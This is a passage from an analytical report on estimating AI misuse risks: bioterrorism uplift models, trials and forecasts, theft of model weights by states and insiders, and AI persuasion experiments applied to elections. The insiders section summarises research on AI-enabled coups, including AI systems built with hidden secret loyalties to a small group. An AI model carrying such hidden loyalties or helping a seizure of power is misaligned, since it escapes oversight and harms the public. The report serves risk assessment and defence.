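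Righetti also adds effects that neither test would measure. The PhDs' success rate doubles, other people's rises twentyfold, and graduates and others become twice as likely to try because success looks more achievable. Adding the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes:

Baseline: 0.15% a year
Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11%: 0.47%
Laboratory success also rises in the other two groups: 0.68%
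Graduates and others also try twice as often: 1.13%

Righetti's simulations give 1.05%, which the report rounds to 1.0%. The 10-point uplift alone would produce about a third of the increase. The rest depends on who else benefits and how many more people are tempted to attempt an attack, and a laboratory trial with science graduates can't measure either.

Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 at about $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability recovers the number of deaths per epidemic behind the headline:

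12,000 ÷ (1.0% − 0.15%) ≈ 1.4 million

But the model's stated figure is 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. The gap probably arises because the headline figures are medians of simulation results. Epidemic deaths are so skewed that the median falls well below the average. An insurer, who needs the average, would multiply 1.05% by 2.5 million and get about 26,000 deaths a year, almost twice the headline figure.

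Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year at baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI, so the two overlap. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI, and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. They had read Righetti's draft before answering, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks, and some of their ranges did not overlap. GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also gives 0.1% to 0.6%, but as Righetti's own conclusion and with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Anyone who quotes the model should therefore say which version they mean.

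The figures also describe AI without safeguards, because Righetti wanted to show how much safeguards would help. In a further scenario where AI also helps to find new dangerous viruses, the probability rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, mainly because Righetti raises the deaths per epidemic to 10 million.

### Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

For a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk directly, rather than estimating its separate factors. They gave the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first under existing conditions and then assuming each of thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities.

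The experts' median forecast was 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The generalists gave similar answers. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a particular known virus, the experts' median was unexpectedly lower, at 1.25%, though this seems a much bigger step towards an attack than doing well on a test. Medians from a few dozen people are noisy, but this result suggests that respondents did not work through a chain of steps as Righetti did.

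In the scenario where half of non-experts succeed, the experts' median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed both of two safeguards were in place. That would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. AI companies would have to keep their models closed and stop users from getting round the safety rules, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material would have to screen their customers and orders. The experts had not tested how well these safeguards would work.

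Part of the study was out of date within months. Most participants expected the capabilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute then ran the troubleshooting test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. The institute thought a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

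Taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 should then have risen to 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed a second panel after August 2025, the median was 0.3% again. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The two panels had different members, and the second panel's question also covered outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, so the medians aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a company has good reason not to treat "1.5% if AI passes this test" as a measured relationship. Respondents may have imagined a more powerful AI than the one that passed.

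Respondents on the second panel also disagreed widely around the median. A quarter gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so these two groups differed by at least 200-fold. The panel's definition of "human-caused" included accidental releases as well as attacks, which makes the event broader than Righetti's. Such an event may have happened before, because specialists disagree about whether some past outbreaks began in laboratories.

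### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested the most disputed part of these estimates in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked unguided in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. The main endpoint, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used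 AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

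The AI group did better on other measures. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%, but the interval includes 1, which means no effect. They chose this analysis after the trial, once they had seen how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered endpoint.

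People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks. On one task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice.

### What the trial does to the estimates

Righetti's main scenario requires AI to raise graduates' success rate by 10 percentage points. A rough calculation from the trial's counts suggests that the group with AI had a success rate about 1 point lower than the group without it, with a 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The mid-2025 models therefore don't appear to have reached the threshold, at least under the trial's conditions.

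For the core sequence, the combined analysis gives an uplift of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying this uplift to graduates and other people in Righetti's model, with everything else unchanged, raises the annual risk from 0.15% to about 0.17%, with a range of 0.14% to 0.20% across the interval. The change is small because PhDs account for most of the baseline risk, and the trial didn't test them. If AI also helped PhDs or drew in more attackers, the risk would be higher.

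The trial can't be used to correct the baseline success rate in the same way. Its 6.6% success rate for people without AI is well above Righetti's 1% for graduates, but the organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and paid people to attend. An attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and materials alone and carry out every stage in sequence. On the other hand, the trial lasted only eight weeks at 20 hours a week, and the survey's respondents expected most successes to come from people who persist for much longer.

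Forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did. Before the results came out, the median member of the second panel predicted that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

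Parry and colleagues also found that the forecasters' estimates moved closer together in the second round. The forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the trial results, so they may have converged partly because people adjusted towards the group. Among the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial best, the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their accuracy on the trial is a reason to give them more weight, but forecasting a laboratory experiment is a different task from forecasting terrorism.

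If a repeat of the trial found a larger effect, with 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without, the panel's median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would thus roughly double the forecast rather than multiply it by five. If half of the AI group succeeded, the median would be 1.3%. A company with a new trial result could use these forecasts to estimate how informed people would interpret it, as long as it presents them as opinions.

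### Newer models

By autumn 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. People are getting better at using AI, and developers can connect models to tools for biology or for automating laboratory work. Even for the mid-2025 models, the uncertainty interval included a 2.5-fold uplift on a typical task.

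A newer comparison points the other way. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both this result and the laboratory trial's can be true, because a novice can copy a correct answer from a screen but still has to do physical work by hand. An assessor who used a computer-based score for the laboratory factor could therefore get the risk wrong. For example, using 4.16 in Righetti's model for everyone except PhDs would roughly double the baseline risk, to about 0.27%.

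Hong and colleagues tested only earlier models, so an assessor of a 2026 model has no laboratory result from their trial to use in the calculation. The updated median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures are harder to rely on because forecasters have erred in both directions. The 2025 respondents underestimated AI, expecting it to match the virologists about five years later than it did, while the second panel overestimated its effect in the laboratory, predicting five times as much success as Hong and colleagues found.

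## Misuse by states and insiders: why past frequency is a poor guide

Rates of misuse are harder to estimate for states and insiders (people whose jobs already give them access to a powerful AI system) than for lone attackers. Righetti's model of biological attacks leaves states out. With 200 million potential lone attackers, an analyst can at least argue about a rate per million. But fewer than ten governments may be able to mount a sophisticated AI-assisted attack, and perhaps a few hundred employees could copy a company's best model. Both groups keep their plans secret and change them when defences change.

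### A handful of actors and an incomplete record

When only a few actors are capable of an attack, a change in one of them can greatly change the yearly rate. Suppose five states could carry out a particular attack, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. Then a new government takes power in one of them, and that state's chance rises to 20%.

Before: 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% a year
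After: 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.80) = 23% a year

One government's decision has raised the risk almost fivefold, and records of past attacks would not have revealed the increase. Insurers avoid this problem by pooling thousands of customers, whose individual changes in risk largely cancel out.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell even which states have offensive programmes, since a government with one has good reason to deny it and other governments may want their rivals to think they have one.

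The cases that become public are a biased sample. Suppose that spies try to steal AI models 40 times and succeed 20 times. The victims notice 16 of the 20 failures but only 2 of the 20 successes, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Known failures: 20 × 80% = 16
Known successes: 20 × 10% = 2
Apparent success rate: 2 ÷ 18 = 11%

The true success rate is 50%, and there were ten times as many successful thefts as anyone knows about. Known cases can also overstate the success rate, because sabotage that causes a blackout makes the news, while plots that security services foil may stay classified.

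### How a defence can move an attack

Even a complete record of past attacks would describe attackers responding to the defences of the time. Suppose a state wants to show it can black out a foreign city and doesn't mind which one. An attack on city A has a 40% chance of success and would do €100 million of damage. An attack on city B, which is larger, has a 30% chance and would do €200 million. The state picks A because it is more likely to succeed there, and the defenders then spend enough on A's grid to halve that chance.

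Expected harm before: 40% × €100 million = €40 million
Forecast if the state still attacks A: 20% × €100 million = €20 million
Result if the state moves to B: 30% × €200 million = €60 million

The new defence works as designed, and expected harm rises by half. But if the state only acts when it has at least a 35% chance of success, the same defence deters it and expected harm falls to zero. An analyst who multiplies fixed probabilities would wrongly estimate €20 million in both cases.

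Estimating the likelihood of an attack can also change it, if the attacker learns of the estimate. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. He picks the third, so the two attacks the experts considered most likely do not happen.

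Past success rates can mislead for a subtler reason, which Brown and Cox show with invented data. Type A attacks have succeeded 505 times out of 1,100 (46%) and type B attacks 110 times out of 1,011 (11%), so a defender who can afford to stop only one type would choose A. The attacker also knows who carried out each attack:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
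| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All teams | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both kinds of team. It looks harder in the totals only because elite teams have nearly always chosen A. If stronger defences against A push everyone towards B, each team's success rate roughly doubles. An AI company that judges its security by past break-ins could underestimate its risk in the same way if the best state hackers have so far focused on other targets.

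### The dispute over the US bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of terrorists using them. DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review it. The review led to a long argument about whether analysts should assign probabilities to an enemy's choices.

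The method came from studies of nuclear reactor safety. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the 2008 review, the assessment divided an attack into 17 stages, including choosing the target, producing the agent and any attempt by the authorities to intercept it. Experts supplied probabilities for the outcomes at each stage. The assessment therefore treated a terrorist's choice among eight types of target as a random event, like the failure of a reactor pump. DHS then rescaled the results so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to one. It did not report the scaling factor, so readers could see how the agents ranked but not how many deaths to expect from each.

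The committee's main objection was that the probability of a terrorist choosing an option did not depend on how much damage it would do. In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review, it proposed three replacements, all of which work out what the attacker would choose. One of them has three steps:

1. The defender invests in protection that the attacker can see.
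2. The attacker picks the option that would do the most damage.
3. The defender limits the damage with whatever it has already bought.

If the attackers want something other than maximum damage, the actual damage will be lower than the model's figure. That figure is therefore an upper limit, provided that the list of attacks is complete and the damage estimates are right. The committee advised against basing any decisions on the 2006 assessment until DHS had corrected the assessment's deficiencies.

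Parnell, Borio and three colleagues (2008), who had all served on the committee, illustrated the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They argued that experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and the choice of planes, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the committee's main one, because any very specific plot is improbable in advance, and an analyst who adds up the risks of thousands of such plots can still find a large total.

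DHS (2008), responding to a draft of the review, said the assessment did account for terrorists' ability to think strategically, because the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered the terrorists' aims. It also argued that terrorists can't reliably find the most damaging option. Even the US government, it said, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack after a decade of sophisticated modelling, so a model would need to use the consequences that terrorists expect. DHS also reported that a simpler analysis done in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. This is only modestly reassuring, because two analyses of the same agents by the same department can share mistakes.

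Both sides had a stake in the outcome. DHS was defending its own work, and the committee's chairman and another member had helped develop two of the proposed replacements.

In 2010 Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the DHS approach in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Brown, one of the committee members, and Cox published their reply the following year. As they quote it, the defence called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk", and its formula was:

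Risk = probability of attack × probability of success if attacked × consequence of success

Ezell and colleagues held that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect terrorism is no different from an earthquake. Brown and Cox replied that terrorists act on their own information, which may be better than the analyst's. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and an undefended success kills a million people. The defender can protect fully against one plan, cutting the deaths to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting them to 200,000. An attacker with no further information would choose B, so the standard analysis recommends protecting fully against B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. The expected deaths follow from Brown and Cox's figures:

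| What the attacker can find out | Full protection against B | Partial protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work (choosing A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the middle row, the attacker learns 60% of the time that B will work, and otherwise tries A. Partial protection then saves 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for full protection against B. When the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Here that means protecting against both plans, which leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker knows nothing more.

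Ezell's side can answer that these figures are themselves probabilities. A defender who suspects that the attacker can test plan B can include this in the calculation and still make the right choice. Brown and Cox accept that this can be modelled, but they object that a single expert figure for the chance of attack leaves it out. They doubt that analysts can determine the figure by imagining what terrorists know, and in a further reply they call this potentially "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't. They also cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that expert forecasts of what adversaries will do are slightly worse than random guesses. The Metaculus forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine show that this claim is too sweeping.

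Arguably, an expert's estimate of the probability of attack can describe the risk under present defences, with very wide uncertainty, but can't be reused unchanged to predict how much a new defence would reduce that risk. This matters when a company wants to claim credit for a safeguard by halving one factor in a risk model and leaving the others unchanged.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had a different criticism of DHS. It thought the process paid too little attention to what is known about adversaries' intentions and abilities, and so gave no indication of how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other threats. Modelling cleverer attackers wouldn't answer this criticism, because assuming that attackers always choose the most damaging option doesn't help an analyst estimate how often anyone attacks.

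### What the nuclear war study recommended

Nuclear war is the most studied risk that depends on the decisions of a few governments. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), commissioned by Congress, examined methods for analysing the risk but did not estimate it. The report found little direct evidence for the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer only limited information about a conflict with modern weapons. The report identified seven classes of scenario that might lead to nuclear war, including escalation, accident and unauthorised use, and warned that they can overlap. For example, an accident might be dangerous mainly because someone misinterprets it, so analysts can't simply add the probabilities of the scenarios together.

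The National Academies committee doubted that an estimate of the overall risk would be relevant to policy, given the uncertainties and decision makers' differing attitudes to risk. It saw more value in narrower questions, such as the probability that a particular detector at a border crossing will register a given level of radiation. It also formally concluded that relative risks may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute ones. The committee was more tolerant of probabilistic risk assessment, the disputed method, than the 2008 committee had been. It listed the method as one tool among several, together with game theory and order-of-magnitude estimates, which begin with extreme bounds and narrow them.

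The study's second volume reported that US agencies often analyse specific questions about nuclear risk but seldom the overall risk. The National Academies committee warned that dividing the work between agencies limits a wider view, and it urged the government to develop specific assessments of the risk of nuclear weapons use. AI companies are similarly tempted to publish the measurements that are easy to make and leave somebody else to assess the overall risk.

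### Insiders at AI companies

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can try to remove its safeguards. An employee might copy the weights for money, out of conviction or under pressure from a foreign government. An outsider could classify such a theft as a state attack, an insider crime or both, so an analyst who estimates the two risks separately may count some thefts twice.

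Secret use leaves even less evidence, because nothing has to be taken out of the company. An employee could give a model tasks that the company would refuse to do for customers, perhaps using an internal version without the usual restrictions. Logs and a second person's approval would make this harder for a junior engineer, but a chief executive may be able to change who reads the logs.

Insider misuse could have much larger consequences if AI systems become far more capable. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could use such systems to seize power. In their online summary, they explain that even dictators today rely on military personnel and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did this work instead, a leader would no longer need to persuade them.

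Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could enable a coup. Institutional leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities needed for a coup. They consider leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try, and they think a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It would be weaker if armed forces kept people in essential roles, or if several rival groups had systems of similar strength. Nobody has observed a coup enabled in any of these ways, so the argument can't be used to calculate a frequency.

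Other industries do have insiders who go wrong. An analyst could look at bank employees who embezzle, officials who pass secrets to foreign governments, staff who steal trade secrets, or guards and technicians who take nuclear material. For a seizure of power, the obvious reference class is past coups. Each has a problem:

- Banks eventually notice missing money, but a copied file isn't missing, so detection rates don't transfer.
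- Officials with security clearances have passed background checks and face long prison sentences for espionage. AI companies' vetting may be lighter.
- Someone who takes nuclear material has to carry it out physically and still needs to build something with it. Stolen weights are usable at once by anyone with suitable computers.
- Past coups depended on soldiers who obeyed, and the new argument is that AI could remove this dependence.

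An estimate of insider theft can depend as much on which employees are counted as on which industry is used for comparison. If a comparable industry has one serious theft a year for every 10,000 employees, the expected number at an AI company with 3,000 employees is 0.3 a year. Counting only the 50 employees who can reach the weights lowers it to 0.005 a year.

All employees: 3,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.3 thefts a year
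Employees with access: 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005 thefts a year

The two answers are a theft about every three years and a theft every 200 years. The 200-year figure assumes that people without access can't get it. It also assumes that the 50 people who have it are no more tempted than other employees, although a foreign intelligence service would approach them because of their access. Comparing the two figures still raises useful questions, such as how many people really have access, but neither belongs in a risk report as the company's probability of theft.

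### What can still be estimated

An analyst who can't defend a probability of attack can still estimate what would happen if somebody attacked. One such estimate is capability given intent, meaning what an adversary with stated resources could do with the model. The company can give testers those resources and a goal, then compare their results with those of a similar team without AI. The comparison supports an estimate of how much the model would help that kind of adversary, but not of whether such an adversary exists.

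The second is the chance of success given an attempt. A company could ask a skilled team to steal a dummy file protected in the same way as the weights. If six of 30 independent attempts succeed, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 39%. But this estimate would be too low for an attacker who can wait. Suppose the chance of success is 5% on nine days out of ten and 60% on the tenth, when a software flaw is unpatched. Attempts on random days succeed 10.5% of the time, while an attacker who waits for the flaw succeeds 60% of the time. Brown and Cox make the same point about patience. Testers should therefore report how long they had and whether they could choose when to attack.

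The third measure is the effort an attack requires. A testing team can record how many skilled people it needed, for how many months, and with what equipment. If a new safeguard means that stealing a model's weights takes twenty people a year instead of two people a month, the theft is out of reach for many criminals. The safeguard may still not deter a government, which could value the weights at far more than the salaries of twenty people.

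The 2008 National Academies committee recommended asking teams to play the terrorists, but noted that such exercises only reveal vulnerabilities and do not directly show how to divide a budget between defences. The company needs to repeat the tests across several targets after each change to see where a sensible attacker would go next.

### Planning against a specified adversary

Regulators can set nuclear security standards without estimating how often attacks will occur. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a design basis threat, a description of the adversary that a protected site must be able to defeat. The public version of the rule includes a well-trained, dedicated group that may have help from an insider, as well as vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. A plant's operator builds its defences to match, and mock attackers test them. The result of that test doesn't depend on how often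 real attacks occur.

An AI regulator could write something similar. For example, a company might have to protect its weights against ten skilled hackers working for a year with the help of one recruited engineer. The company could then test its defenses against that adversary, and an insurer could compare how well two companies would withstand it.

When the regulator writes the description of the adversary, it still has to judge how strong an attack a company can reasonably be expected to resist. No power company has to defend its plant against an invading army, partly because that is a government's job and partly because of the cost. The description can also become outdated as the threat changes. In *Nuclear Power*, testimony given to Congress for its audit office, Wells (2006) reported that plants had upgraded their security but that the commission needed to improve its process for revising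 the design basis threat. AI may require more frequent revisions, because attackers' tools improve with the models the companies are trying to protect.

A company can write the specification itself when the adversary is a thief or a recruited engineer. If the adversary might be its own chief executive, someone the chief executive can't fire has to write the specification and run the test.

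## Persuasion and influence: measured effects on opinion, unmeasured harm to society

A government that wants to sway a foreign election doesn't need to steal a model's weights, because it can use the same chatbots as everyone else. So can a political party, a charity or a swindler. Researchers have measured how much a conversation with an AI system changes people's opinions, in studies with tens of thousands of participants, whereas analysts of state attacks have no comparable measurements. Much less is known about how those changes in opinion add up to harm to a society.

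### What the experiments measured

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

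The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, so an effect of 10 points means that average agreement was 10 points higher, not that 10% of people changed sides. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. For two of the models, conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

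Instructions and training mattered more than model size. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points, about twice the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from ten times as much computing power in training.

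*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes. Their human partners included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

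| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI seems to lead because it supplies more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A messaging service might therefore weaken automated persuasion by limiting the length and speed of replies.

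The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. After talking with AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

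The researchers preregistered the four experiments and assigned participants at random, and AI led on all ten policy issues. Few other inputs to an AI risk model have evidence this good. The follow-up wasn't preregistered, but an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear.

### From one conversation to an election

Suppose a covert operation sends an opening message to 10 million voters several months before an election in which 30 million people will vote. Some recipients have a full conversation with the AI, some of the change in their opinions lasts until election day, and some of that lasting change affects how they vote. Rival campaigns then win some of those votes back.

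| Step | Central value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients who have a full conversation | 2% | 0.1% to 10% | Guessed |
| Effect left on election day | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 points | Measured |
| Votes switched per 100 people for each point of opinion | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | Guessed |
| Share of switched votes that rivals don't win back | 50% | 20% to 100% | Guessed |

The central values give a small number of votes:

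Conversations: 10 million × 2% = 200,000
Votes switched: 200,000 × 1.9 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 1,900
Votes still switched after rival campaigns: 1,900 × 50% = 950

Whether 950 votes matter depends on how close the election is. An analyst can estimate this from polls and past results. Suppose these suggest that the margin could fall anywhere from a 5-point defeat to a 5-point win, a span of 3 million votes, with every value equally likely. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so the chance that the operation decides the election is:

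2 × 950 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.06%, or about one in 1,600

A regulator shouldn't use that figure. If only the measured effect varies within its range, the operation switches 200 to 1,650 votes. If only the three guesses vary, it switches 4 to 19,000. The three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the experiments don't rule it out. Better persuasion experiments would barely narrow the range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the guesses.

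Even the measured step depends on timing. If the conversations took place the day before the vote, the effect would be closer to 12.9 points and the operation would switch about 6,450 votes. The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly, so assuming a constant rate of decay would probably give the wrong estimate for dates in between. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. At that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but the 2026 follow-up, which used a different model, found that about a seventh remained. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

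It is also hard to estimate what share of recipients would have a full conversation. Participants in the experiments had signed up for paid research, whereas voters can ignore a stranger's message. Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck in 2025, because long, information-heavy conversations are the most persuasive and may be the hardest to bring about outside a survey. The people who do reply may be easier or harder to persuade than average. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. If well-informed people are more likely to reply, multiplying the average effect by the number of conversations could give the wrong total.

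Inferring changes in behaviour from changes in opinion is harder still. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work finding that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at prompting political action. A model that is better at changing opinions might therefore be no better at changing votes. The donation experiment shows that AI can affect behaviour, but it used a different prompt, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than choosing how to vote.

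The experiments support an estimate of the average change in opinion among people like their participants who complete a political conversation with a model. A company with usage logs could multiply that estimate by the number of political conversations users have with its model. But it could not justify converting the result into votes, because the experiments don't measure how many votes a given change in opinion produces.

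The logs would also omit some operations. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies. This raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an older version of GPT-4o's. An operation could run such a model on its own computers, where no AI company would see the conversations.

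The marginal risk depends on what AI replaces. If AI takes over conversations that human persuaders would have had, the lasting gain is only the 1.5-point gap measured in the follow-up. But few campaigns could afford 200,000 human conversations. At 14 minutes each and the £140 an hour that canvassers earned in the experiments, they would cost about £6.5 million in wages. AI may therefore add more risk by increasing the number of conversations than by making each one more persuasive.

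### Evidence from real campaigns

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. Their sources include a case study by the company Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models. Such reports can show that somebody used AI in a campaign. To show that it changed the result, an investigator would also need to know how people would have voted without it.

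Research on older methods of persuasion gives some idea of what to expect from AI. The same paper cites 59 randomised experiments on political advertising, which found small effects regardless of the message or sender. It also cites studies in which text messages measurably affected voters' behaviour, and field experiments in which long conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes. Researchers can measure these effects because a cooperating campaign can leave some voters out at random.

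Investigators of a covert influence operation can count its accounts and posts, and sometimes the people who saw them, but they have no randomized control group because those people weren't chosen at random. Suppose that 70% of those who saw an operation's posts voted for its candidate, compared with 45% of everyone else. If 69% and 44% already supported the candidate before the operation began, support rose by one point in both groups, and the 25-point gap reflects who followed the accounts rather than an effect of the posts.

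Even an ideal trial would struggle with effects this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in an evenly split vote, researchers need about 39,000 people in each group:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000

In the invented operation, 950 votes among 10 million recipients is a change of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Detecting it would take more than 400 million people in each group, over ten times the number who vote in that election. If researchers instead recruited only people who agree to chat, and gave half of them a conversation about something other than politics, they would need about 170,000 people per group. Ballots are secret, so they would also have to rely on participants to report their votes accurately.

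A study that finds no effect on an election is weak evidence that the effect was zero, and its result may be compatible with an operation that decided a very close race. Officials who announce that AI had no impact on an election are often claiming more than anyone could have measured, as are campaign consultants who take credit for a narrow win.

### Why the harm has no agreed unit

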